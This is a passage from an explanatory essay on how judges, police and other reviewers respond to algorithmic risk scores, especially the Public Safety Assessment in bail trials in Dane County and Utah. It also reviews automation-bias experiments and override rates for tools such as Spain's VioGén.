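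This suggests that a bail judge who sees the dismissal in the file will usually believe it. The danger is that she will be too busy to open the file. The joystick in the simulator needed constant attention, and a commissioner in Dane County has to follow two lawyers and look up past cases in the same few minutes.

Long runs of correct results probably also make reviewers less likely to check. If one PSA printout in 100 contained a mistake, a commissioner in Dane County would see one every few sessions, and checking the other 99 would turn up nothing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes research on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

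Students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong instructions and missed more unannounced events. Skitka's team tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the people working alone. Telling students that they had to verify the instructions made no difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

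A bail hearing has one advantage over these crews, in which both students had the same goal. A public defender wants to find any mistake that makes her client look risky, so she will mention the dismissed charge if she knows about it. She has less reason to point out a mistake that makes him look safe, but the prosecutor might do so. Neither lawyer can do much if the printout arrives late.

The threat of blame has mixed effects. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding some professional pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel that way. Fear of blame could also discourage a judge from departing from the score, as it seemed to do for the Canadian judges and lawyers in the survey on risk tools.

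The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that had never appeared. So a judge could sincerely say she had checked the file when she had only expected it to agree with the score.

Experience doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Dratsch et al. (2023) found that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms. Alberdi et al. (2009) think the term "over-reliance" can be misleading, because it encourages employers to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

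### Harsh mistakes

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts correct a mistake less often when they think a machine made it. They showed teachers a student's work with a deliberately wrong mark and asked them to mark it themselves. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the original mark, and told the others that an AI system had.

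According to the news site Silicon Canals, the study included 1,339 working teachers across Greece, each of whom saw exercises in their own subject. The suggested mark was always 5. Some teachers saw work in which the student got four of five answers right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw work with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous.

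Teachers corrected overly generous marks about equally often whether they thought AI or a colleague had suggested them. When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave marks that were on average 22% further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The 22% refers to the size of the error, not the number of teachers who missed it. If the colleague group was off by one point on average, the AI group would have been off by 1.22.

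Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people see strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. The effect doesn't seem to depend on teachers liking AI, judging by the title of Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

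If judges reacted the same way, they would be slower to correct a score that was too high than one that was too low. Defendants would then be least protected from the mistakes that could put them in jail. But a wrong mark on a school exercise has much smaller consequences than a wrong bail decision, and the teachers in the study had no one arguing for the student.

### When the reviewer has views of her own

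A reviewer might notice that a recommendation is unfair and follow it anyway. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to each make twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or loan.

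The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that didn't use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

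The warning seemed to make little difference, since people were no less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. The fair system didn't remove the bias against Italians.

But the professionals didn't follow either system very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Following either system every time would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. However, a biased system can make a reviewer's decisions more biased even if the reviewer rejects much of its advice.

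The experiment is a better test of whether reviewers correct a known bias than of whether they notice a hidden one. The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the biased system. In follow-up interviews, some said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A bail judge has no such financial incentive, but she may feel similar pressure to follow her court's policy.

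Reviewers may also follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe about a group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. They showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance from either source if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

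The evidence from Gaudeul and colleagues is also mixed. They conclude that the professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, but those preferences affected choices about as much among people who had no AI system. The systems didn't stop people from acting on their biases, though they didn't seem to make it easier.

In a simulation of pretrial decisions, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict defendants' risk with or without a risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor judges of its accuracy. Using the scores also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. A county that tested the tool alone for racial bias would miss bias that appeared when people used it.

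### Whether explanations help

Green's review found that explaining an algorithm's output doesn't generally help people use it better. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, describes an experiment with a similar result. Participants didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. The researchers accept that oversight sometimes works. For example, human operators have taken control of self-driving cars in time, and many users have spotted factual errors by ChatGPT.

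Explanations can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. In an experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), 228 people screened entries in an innovation competition, some of them with recommendations from GPT-4, a language model. On questions of subjective judgment, those who received recommendations were more likely to follow one that came with written reasons. That is useful if the reasons are good, but a language model can also write fluent reasons for a bad recommendation.

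An explanation probably helps more if the reviewer can check it. If the printout lists a pending charge, our shoplifter's lawyer can reply that a court has dismissed it. If it lists a missed hearing, she can explain that he was in hospital. But if every fact is right and only the prediction is wrong, an explanation will just show how the facts produced the score.

Gaudeul and colleagues gave everyone who used an AI system a breakdown of how each fact affected an applicant's grade, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the breakdown helped. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a trial to test whether explanations and other context help teachers distinguish good AI advice from bad.

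People may not check an AI system's work even when checking is easy. A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors over the past three years. One Alabama lawyer who had cited an invented case promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more invented cases "at the end of the very next sentence", a judge noted. The database can't show how often lawyers miss such errors, because it includes only errors that courts addressed and covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers.

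Warnings about biased AI don't seem to help much either. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites research showing that warned users are no better at avoiding its effects. Requarth describes a neuroscientist who used AI feedback on her grant proposals and wasn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". Skitka's results give some hope, since students who learned about specific kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, though still more than a third of them.

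### Rejecting good advice

People can also reject an algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a person.

Other experiments found the opposite preference. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which members of the public relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The results may be compatible, since people could trust an algorithm at first and lose confidence after seeing it fail, while forgiving a person for the same mistake.

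If so, the selective labels problem could mislead bail judges about the tool, because they would see only its mistaken releases. A judge could lose confidence in the tool's advice to release people while continuing to trust its advice to jail them, even if the tool made both kinds of mistake equally often.

In interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked officials who deal directly with the public how they used decision tools. They most often combined the tool with their own judgment, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. Dane County's commissioner, who used some parts of the PSA and largely ignored others, fits the most common pattern. But interviews probably understate deference, because people who don't notice that they have followed a mistake can't report it.

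A reviewer who often rejects good advice can do more harm than one who misses some errors. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, and the algorithm makes the wrong recommendation in ten of them because of mistaken records. If she catches half of these errors, she helps five defendants. If she also wrongly rejects 2% of the other 990 recommendations, she makes about 20 new mistakes. An experiment that counts only the errors she catches would overstate her usefulness.

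### Testing judges

Experiments like these can show that people miss errors, but not how often bail judges do. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, while court records, like algorithms, can be wrong. The students also had no training in the job, and their mistakes sent nobody to jail. Judges have more reason to be careful and more experience of how records go wrong. They also make the same kind of decision for years, which could make them better at spotting odd cases or less likely to look for them.

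A better experiment would use working bail judges and real files from closed cases. For each file, researchers could randomly give the judge a correct score, a wrong score or no score, with some wrong scores too high and others too low. Judges would have the same few minutes as in court, and in some cases a defence lawyer would speak. Wrong scores would have to be rare, because judges who found one in every third file would soon start looking for them.

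Researchers would insert mistakes that judges could detect from the file, such as the dismissed charge, so that the right answer didn't depend on guessing how anyone would have behaved. In other cases, they could have the defence lawyer mention a fact the score leaves out, such as the hospital stay, to see whether judges used it sensibly. They would then count both the mistakes judges caught and the correct recommendations they changed for no good reason. Comparing these judges with others who saw no score would show whether a wrong score made judges miss something they would otherwise have noticed.

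Such an experiment would show whether judges can catch mistakes that the evidence reveals. Because of the selective labels problem, it couldn't show whether they can recognise a wrong prediction when all the records are right. Judges who know that researchers are watching may also check more carefully than usual. A court can't deliberately give real defendants wrong scores, but it can randomly choose which cases come with a score and compare the judges' decisions.

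## What changed when judges were given risk scores

Courts in Dane County and four Utah counties have run trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score. Judges saw the PSA for a randomly chosen group of defendants but not for the rest, and researchers tracked what happened to both groups. These trials can show whether giving judges a risk score changes who has to pay for release, how many people miss court or commit new offences, and the size of racial gaps.

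### The Dane County trial

A clerk in Dane County numbered each case as it came in. If the last digit was even, court staff gave the commissioner a printout with the PSA's scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. He decided the other cases without one. Only the clerk knew which numbers came next, so prosecutors couldn't time a case to get the digit they preferred.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on the first arrests of 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

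The printout made the commissioner somewhat more likely to follow the PSA's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that his decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. By their counts, though, he set cash bail about as often with the printout as without it.

| Share of defendants given cash bail | Without the printout | With the printout |
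|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| **All defendants** | **238 of 943 (25%)** | **243 of 948 (26%)** |

The PSA seems to have changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, but not how many. The shoplifter, for whom it recommended cash bail, would have been a little worse off with an even case number.

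If the PSA had helped the commissioner pick the right people for cash bail, he should have made fewer mistakes when he had it. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again. The other, a false positive, is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

Researchers can't count the false positives directly because of the selective labels problem, but they can still work out whether the printout led to more or fewer of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the printout, the commissioner gives signature bonds to 580 people who then behave well, and with it he gives them to 600. People were assigned to the groups at random, so each group should contain about the same number who would behave well on a signature bond. If 20 more of them got one with the printout, about 20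 fewer must have received needless cash bail.

The commissioner agreed with the PSA more often, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in his decisions, whether measured by missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. Their estimates were fairly precise.

### What the trial says about race

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found that the PSA had little effect on racial differences in the commissioner's decisions. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the racial gap in signature bonds shrank from about four percentage points to about one when the commissioner had the PSA printout. By the paper's counts, 76.6% of white defendants and 72.7% of non-white defendants received signature bonds without the printout, compared with 75.0% and 73.7%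 with it.

However, with so few cases, the margin of error on that change is about eight points either way. The trial's results are therefore consistent with the PSA having closed the gap, reversed it or more than doubled it.

The evidence on differences by sex is also tentative. The PSA may have made the commissioner more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women, and differences found in small groups often disappear when more data come in.

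### How the PSA would have done alone

The PSA never decided a case in Dane County, but staff calculated its recommendation for every defendant, including those whose printout the commissioner didn't see. Ben-Michael and colleagues used these recommendations to work out the best and worst results the PSA could have produced if it had made the decisions.

In 659 of the 943 cases without a printout, the commissioner made the same choice as the PSA, so replacing him with the PSA would have changed nothing. In another 195, the PSA recommended cash bail and he gave a signature bond. We know how these defendants behaved on a signature bond, so we know which choice was right. In the remaining 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and he set cash bail, so we don't know how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

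Suppose, using an invented split, that 45 of the 195 missed court and 150 did not. Cash bail would have been right for the 45 and wrong for the 150, so the PSA would have made 105 more mistakes than the commissioner in this group. If all 89 of the people whose outcomes are unknown would have come to court, the commissioner was wrong about every one of them, but the PSA would still have made 16 more mistakes overall. If none of them would have come, it would have made 194 more.

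Data from the other half of the trial narrow this range. The commissioner set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 7% of cases when he had the printout, compared with 9% when he didn't, so fewer outcomes are missing. Because the two groups are alike, researchers can use what they learn from one to help estimate outcomes in the other.

In the real data, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioner, particularly among non-white defendants. There was generally no clear difference in mistaken releases.

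Part of this result follows from how harsh the county's framework was. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the commissioner set it for about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest, so almost any system that sets more cash bail will have more false positives for violence. We would also expect a harsher system to release fewer people by mistake, but the PSA's extra bail didn't clearly do that.

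Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the commissioner with the PSA under different assumptions about how bad a needless bail order is relative to a mistaken release. For violent arrests, the commissioner did better if a needless bail order was at least about a third as bad as a mistaken release. For missed hearings, it had to be at least 1.6 times as bad. Below those levels the comparison was inconclusive, and no weighting they tried favoured the PSA.

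The data also suggest that the commissioner should see the PSA in only a few cases, when both scores are fairly high and the violence flag is on. Following this rule would have prevented only about one mistake in every 100 cases.

The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model Meta released in April 2024, the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too set far more needless cash bail than the commissioner. Llama 3 is now very old for a language model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. A better model might make better decisions from the same facts, but it would still lack what the police officer wrote and what the public defender said unless someone provided that information.

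### The Utah trial

Judges in Utah had much less information, because they decided from a paper file without hearing from either side. Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. Each defendant stayed in the same group for any later arrests, so judges saw the PSA for all of that person's arrests or for none. The trial left out some people with records from other states, because Utah's software couldn't read those records.

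Here the PSA did change how many people had to pay bail. According to the counts in the paper, judges released 18.3% of defendants on their own recognizance without the PSA and 23.6% with it. The difference of about five people in every 100 is much too large to be chance.

The judges were still far harsher than the PSA, which recommended release on own recognizance for about 65% of defendants. Without the PSA, judges granted this release to only 20% of these defendants. With it, they granted the release to 28% and set cash bail for nearly all the others.

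About 17% of defendants whose judges saw the PSA had a new arrest within two years, compared with about 16% of those whose judges did not. These figures combine the paper's rates for different groups. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out an increase of two percentage points.

Whether the extra releases were worth it depends partly on how bad we think cash bail is. Imai and colleagues treat a new offence by a released person as a harm of 1, and let the harm of cash bail vary from 0 to 1. At 0.5, setting bail for two people would be as bad as one new offence. They also let bail count as worse when the person would not have committed a new offence without it. This is part of their argument for "triage scores", which would estimate how each possible decision would change a person's behaviour.

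The more harmful the researchers assumed cash bail to be, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA than without it, so the case for showing judges the PSA is weaker if bail does little harm. When the researchers assumed that bail was very harmful, and especially bad when needless, judges with or without the PSA did much worse than a simple rule the researchers had built from the trial's data. But a rule may look better on the data used to build it than it would in a new county.

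Following the PSA alone would have raised the share of defendants released on their own recognizance from about one in five to about two in three. The PSA separated people by risk to some extent. Among defendants whose judges never saw it, 13% of those it would have released were arrested again, compared with 22% of the rest. But most of those it would have released had received cash bail, and some may have spent part of the two years in jail, where they couldn't be arrested again, so the rate might not stay at 13% if a court released them all.

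To estimate what would have happened under a different decision, researchers compare similar people who received different decisions. They have to assume that they can see everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. That assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because Imai and colleagues had the same files as the judges, including the officers' written accounts. It could still be wrong if, for example, a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case. Comparing judges with and without the PSA is safer, because when the only choice is between release and cash bail, the comparison relies on random assignment alone.

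Even then, any assessment of the PSA alone would depend on values, because using it would spare a very large number of people cash bail but lead to an uncertain number of new offences.

### Why the two places differ

The two trials look more alike when we compare what the PSA recommended with what judges were already doing.

| | Dane County | Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
| How the judge decided | Short hearing with lawyers | Paper file, no hearing |
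| PSA recommended release without a deposit | 64% | 65% |
| Judges released without a deposit, no PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Judges released without a deposit, with PSA | 74% | 24% |
| Judge matched the recommendation, no PSA | 70% | 42% |
| Judge matched the recommendation, with PSA | 76% | 48% |

(A match in Utah means only that the judge and the PSA both chose own-recognizance release or both chose something else.)

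In both Dane County and Utah, seeing the PSA made judges' decisions about six percentage points more likely to match its recommendation. The effect on release depended on how often judges already released people. Dane County's commissioner already released more people without a deposit than the PSA recommended. Seeing the PSA helped some defendants and hurt others, so the total number released without a deposit barely changed. Utah's judges released far fewer people than the PSA recommended, and nearly all the change there was towards release. Even when the PSA didn't recommend own-recognizance release, judges who saw the PSA were no less likely to grant that kind of release.

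This suggests that a county can't predict the effect of a risk tool from the tool alone. The same scores could reduce cash bail where judges are strict and increase it where they are lenient. A county that wants fewer people in jail should first compare its judges' decisions with its framework's recommendations.

The hearing may also matter. Judges in both places could look up a defendant's record, but Utah's judges otherwise had only the charges and a short statement from the police, while Dane County's commissioner also heard from two lawyers. The PSA might therefore have added more to what Utah's judges knew. The trials can't separate this explanation from the first, because the two places differed in both ways.

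Neither trial's bail figures measure how many days people spent in jail. Some Utah defendants given cash bail will have paid it, and others will have had it changed at a later hearing. Five more releases in every 100 first decisions could therefore mean a smaller change in the jail population.

### Kentucky, where the effect faded

Kentucky's experience shows what can happen over a longer period than the trials covered. A 2011 law there required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. Release without money bail became the default for people with low or moderate scores, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

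In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used more than a million Kentucky cases to study a law that required judges to consider risk scores. Judges considerably changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Over the next few years, judges drifted back towards their old habits. Missed hearings and new arrests also rose after the law took effect. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for trends that differed across the state.

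A researcher who stopped collecting data after six months would have reported a much bigger success. It's not certain why the effect faded. Judges may have lost interest in the scores once they were no longer new. They may also have lost confidence in the scores after some of the people they released committed new crimes.

Albright used the same reform to study why recommendations affect judges. Many Kentucky judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation of release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), she compared defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk before and after the change. The recommendation made lenient bail decisions about 40% more common in these cases.

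The recommendation gave judges little information about risk that they didn't already have, so better prediction can't easily explain the effect. Albright thinks it protected judges from blame, since a judge who followed it could point to it if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Her results are consistent with this explanation, though they don't show what any judge was thinking.

If Albright is right, a court could get some of the benefit without a better tool, just by telling judges that release is the expected decision. A harsh recommendation would also have a downside even when the score is accurate, because a judge who releases someone against it has more to fear.

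### Reforms that changed several things at once

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, switched from an older risk tool to the PSA in 2014 and changed other bail policies at about the same time. MDRC, a nonprofit research organisation, compared cases from before and after these changes in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019). The county set money bail less often and released more people, and MDRC found no evidence of an increase in missed hearings or new charges.

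Much of this change came before a judge had received a PSA report. Magistrates, who set the first bail soon after an arrest, had already started to ask for money less often. The county's decision to reduce money bail therefore probably mattered more than the PSA scores did.

New Jersey's results are even harder to interpret. In January 2017, the state introduced the PSA in all its courts and almost abolished cash bail. The same law let judges detain people outright after a hearing, created a statewide service to supervise released defendants, and set time limits for bringing detained people to trial. According to the state courts' own figures, the pretrial jail population fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018.

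Part of that fall came before the reform took effect, as police and courts prepared for it. Police also began issuing more summonses, which let people go home without a bail decision. A judge who can no longer set $5,000 bail has to choose between release and a detention hearing, with or without a score. Nobody can say how much of the 44% drop would have happened without the PSA.

Crime and missed hearings changed much less than the jail population. The state courts compared defendants from 2014 with those from 2017 and found that the share of hearings they attended fell from about 93% to 89%, while the share charged with a new serious crime while on release rose from about 13% to 14%. Thousands fewer Black people were in jail after the reform, but the racial disparity did not change. Black people made up 54% of the jail population both before and after.

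New Jersey is good evidence that a state can jail far fewer people while using risk scores, without a large rise in crime, but it isn't evidence that the scores were necessary. Illinois, where scores are optional, also jailed fewer people at first after it ended cash bail.

### When judges adapt to the trial

A randomised trial avoids the problem of several reforms arriving together, but the Dane County results depend on the assumption that seeing the PSA in one case didn't affect the commissioner's decision in another. The same commissioner heard cases with and without the printout, often on the same afternoon.

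The judge might have noticed that the PSA gives a lot of weight to a pending charge and started looking for pending charges in every case. His decisions without the printout would then have moved closer to the PSA's scores. Suppose giving judges a score in every case would raise the release rate from 20% to 30%, but half of that effect spreads to cases without a score. The release rate in the trial would be 25% without a score and 30% with one, so the trial would find only half of the true effect.

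The trial could also overstate the PSA's effect. A judge who gets the printout in only some cases may pay attention to it because it's unusual, and might stop reading it if it came with every case. Or she might come to depend on it and make worse decisions when it was missing. The PSA would then look helpful in the trial even if her decisions with it were no better than before.

Both research teams limited their analysis to first arrests, so that a judge's experience of a defendant in one group couldn't affect that person's later cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also cite earlier tests that found no sign that one case influenced another. These precautions help, but limiting the data to first arrests doesn't stop a judge from learning how the PSA works.

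A trial may also leave out the protection from blame that Albright describes. If the public doesn't expect judges to follow the PSA, a recommendation that only some judges see does little to protect them. The recommendation could protect them more once a state has written the PSA into law and local newspapers have reported it.

### What would settle the question

The complete Dane County results would be a good start, since they should cover more than twice as many cases as the interim analyses. The Utah trial was part of a series that tested the PSA in several places with similar designs. Comparing all the trials could show whether scores matter most where judges are harsher than the tool, or where judges have the least other information.

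A new trial could assign whole courthouses to use the PSA or not, so that no judge would decide some cases with it and others without it. It could also vary the share of cases in which judges see a score, from a quarter to all, and check whether this changes how they respond. The trial would need to run for several years, since Kentucky's early results were misleading, and to measure days in jail as well as bail orders.

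Researchers could show some judges only the scores and others only the recommendation, to test whether judges respond to the prediction or to the protection from blame it gives them. If the recommendation caused most of the change in judges' decisions, courts could spend less effort on improving predictions and more on deciding what to recommend.

Measuring changes in racial gaps would require the most data. To measure a change in Dane County's gap to within two percentage points, a trial would need about 29,000 cases, roughly 15 times as many as the interim analysis had. A county the size of Dane might take decades to collect that many, so several states would probably have to run the same trial together.

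## How often officials override, and whether their overrides help

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation departed from it in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and about half in the Utah counties. Judges in some other American courts depart further from the recommendations they get. New York City has its own assessment of how likely people are to return to court. From 2021 to 2023, it recommended release on own recognizance for 79% of people charged with a violent felony, but judges granted it to only 25% (Goh, Rempel and Weill, *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, 2025). Judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023).

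Spanish police, by contrast, rarely overrule their algorithm. The system, VioGén, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be hurt again. It turns the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the abuser used a weapon, into a score that affects whether police patrol near her home or monitor the man's movements. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

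Two other studies report override rates and examine whether the overrides helped. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

| Reviewer | What counts as an override | How often | Source |
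|---|---|---|---|
| New York judges, violent felonies | Tool recommended own-recognizance release, judge chose something else | 70% | Goh and colleagues |
| New York judges, nonviolent felonies | Same | 49% | Goh and colleagues |
| New York judges, misdemeanours | Same | 17% | Goh and colleagues |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Tool recommended detention, defendant went free before trial | 54% | Angelova and colleagues |
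| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Tool recommended release, defendant stayed in jail | 12% | Angelova and colleagues |
| Allegheny County hotline workers | Tool called for an investigation, worker declined | 34% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| Spanish police | Officer changed the risk score | About 5% | The Star |

The Spanish figure counts changes to the score itself, while the others count decisions that differ from a recommended action. A judge who accepted that our shoplifter has a 73% chance of coming to court, but thought that was too low to release him, would count as overriding the tool. The New York figures also include some fairly mild departures. Judges set bail or jailed the defendant in 41% of the violent felony cases in which the tool had recommended release, and nearly all the other departures were supervised release, which lets people go home.

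Agreement doesn't show that anyone read the recommendation. Goh and colleagues couldn't tell whether New York judges considered the assessment. Judges release most people charged with misdemeanours anyway, so they would often match the tool by coincidence. Similarly, an officer who keeps 95% of VioGén's scores may have checked each one and agreed, or may have accepted them without checking.

### Why some reviewers override more

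Even allowing for these differences in counting, judges probably depart from algorithms more than police officers do. One reason is that judges are more independent. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) of the research organisation RAND note in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that most places that use pretrial tools generally can't require judges to follow them. Police officers have superiors who can tell them how to use a tool.

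Local habits also affect how often judges follow recommendations. In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of recommendations for own-recognizance release, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In Pennsylvania, *Ghosting the Machine* attributes judges' neglect of the sentencing tool to organisational factors, such as different county norms about presentence investigations, rather than to distrust of algorithms. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool.

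Reviewers may still override an algorithm when they have little time or must justify doing so. The mid-Atlantic judges overrode 18% of all recommendations in hearings of less than five minutes, although De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure to over-reliance. Allegheny County's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores, and they still rejected a third of them.

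Fear of blame may explain the direction of overrides better than how often they happen, since judges can expect blame mainly for mistaken releases. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found that judges in a large southeastern county often replaced the tool's recommendation with something harsher, and that the tool did little to reduce time spent in jail. Immigration officers rejected well over half of their algorithm's recommendations to release people but hardly any to detain them, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*.

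Elections briefly make judges more worried about blame, so researchers can use them to test how that worry affects overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra compliance doesn't seem to have made anyone safer.

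Accepting the score is probably the safest choice for a Spanish officer. If she lowers it and the woman is attacked, she is responsible for that decision. Raising it commits patrols that her station may not have. No one has compared police officers and judges using the same tool, so these explanations are plausible guesses.

### What Spain's figures can't tell us

A low override rate can do harm because the scores are sometimes wrong. About 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk reported being harmed again, as did 14% of those it rated at low risk. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the system had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low.

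The 55 low scores among the deaths are less damning than they sound, because most women in the system have low scores. The share was about 85% in November 2024, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that women with low scores make up a smaller share of the deaths than of the cases, as we would expect if the scores had some predictive value. They don't show how many of the 55 low scores an attentive officer could have corrected.

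No one can say whether the 5% of scores that officers changed became more accurate. In *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan Jose Medina told the BBC that "we don't have good answers" about how police use the tool. The interior ministry has rarely given academics access to the data. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, repeatedly offered the ministry a free internal audit. When nothing came of the offers, it examined the system from outside. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 35% of women knew their own risk score, which means the others couldn't tell an officer if it was wrong.

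### Testing judges' overrides

The mid-Atlantic city has much better data. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant scores from 1 to 6, much as the PSA does, and recommended detention for those with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. The law required judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, so pretrial misconduct is a fair measure of their decisions.

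As in the New York simulation, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness alone doesn't count as a mistake. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimate how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. If more of the 80 she released did so, her overrides made her decisions less accurate.

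The judge jailed some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so the researchers face the selective labels problem. They also rely on the nearly random assignment of judges within each shift, but they use it to estimate how everyone below a given score would have behaved if released.

Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low scores, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. If we extend a line through these two points, we would expect 14% to commit misconduct if a judge released everyone with a low score. The researchers drew such a line through the rates for all 62 judges and repeated this for different score cut-offs. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers didn't have to extend the line far.

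An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The version published in 2025 in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same 90% and 10% estimates.

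These estimates describe the group, because most judges heard too few cases for the researchers to grade them individually. The margin of error on the 90% is about 12 percentage points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or above 20%. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between them.

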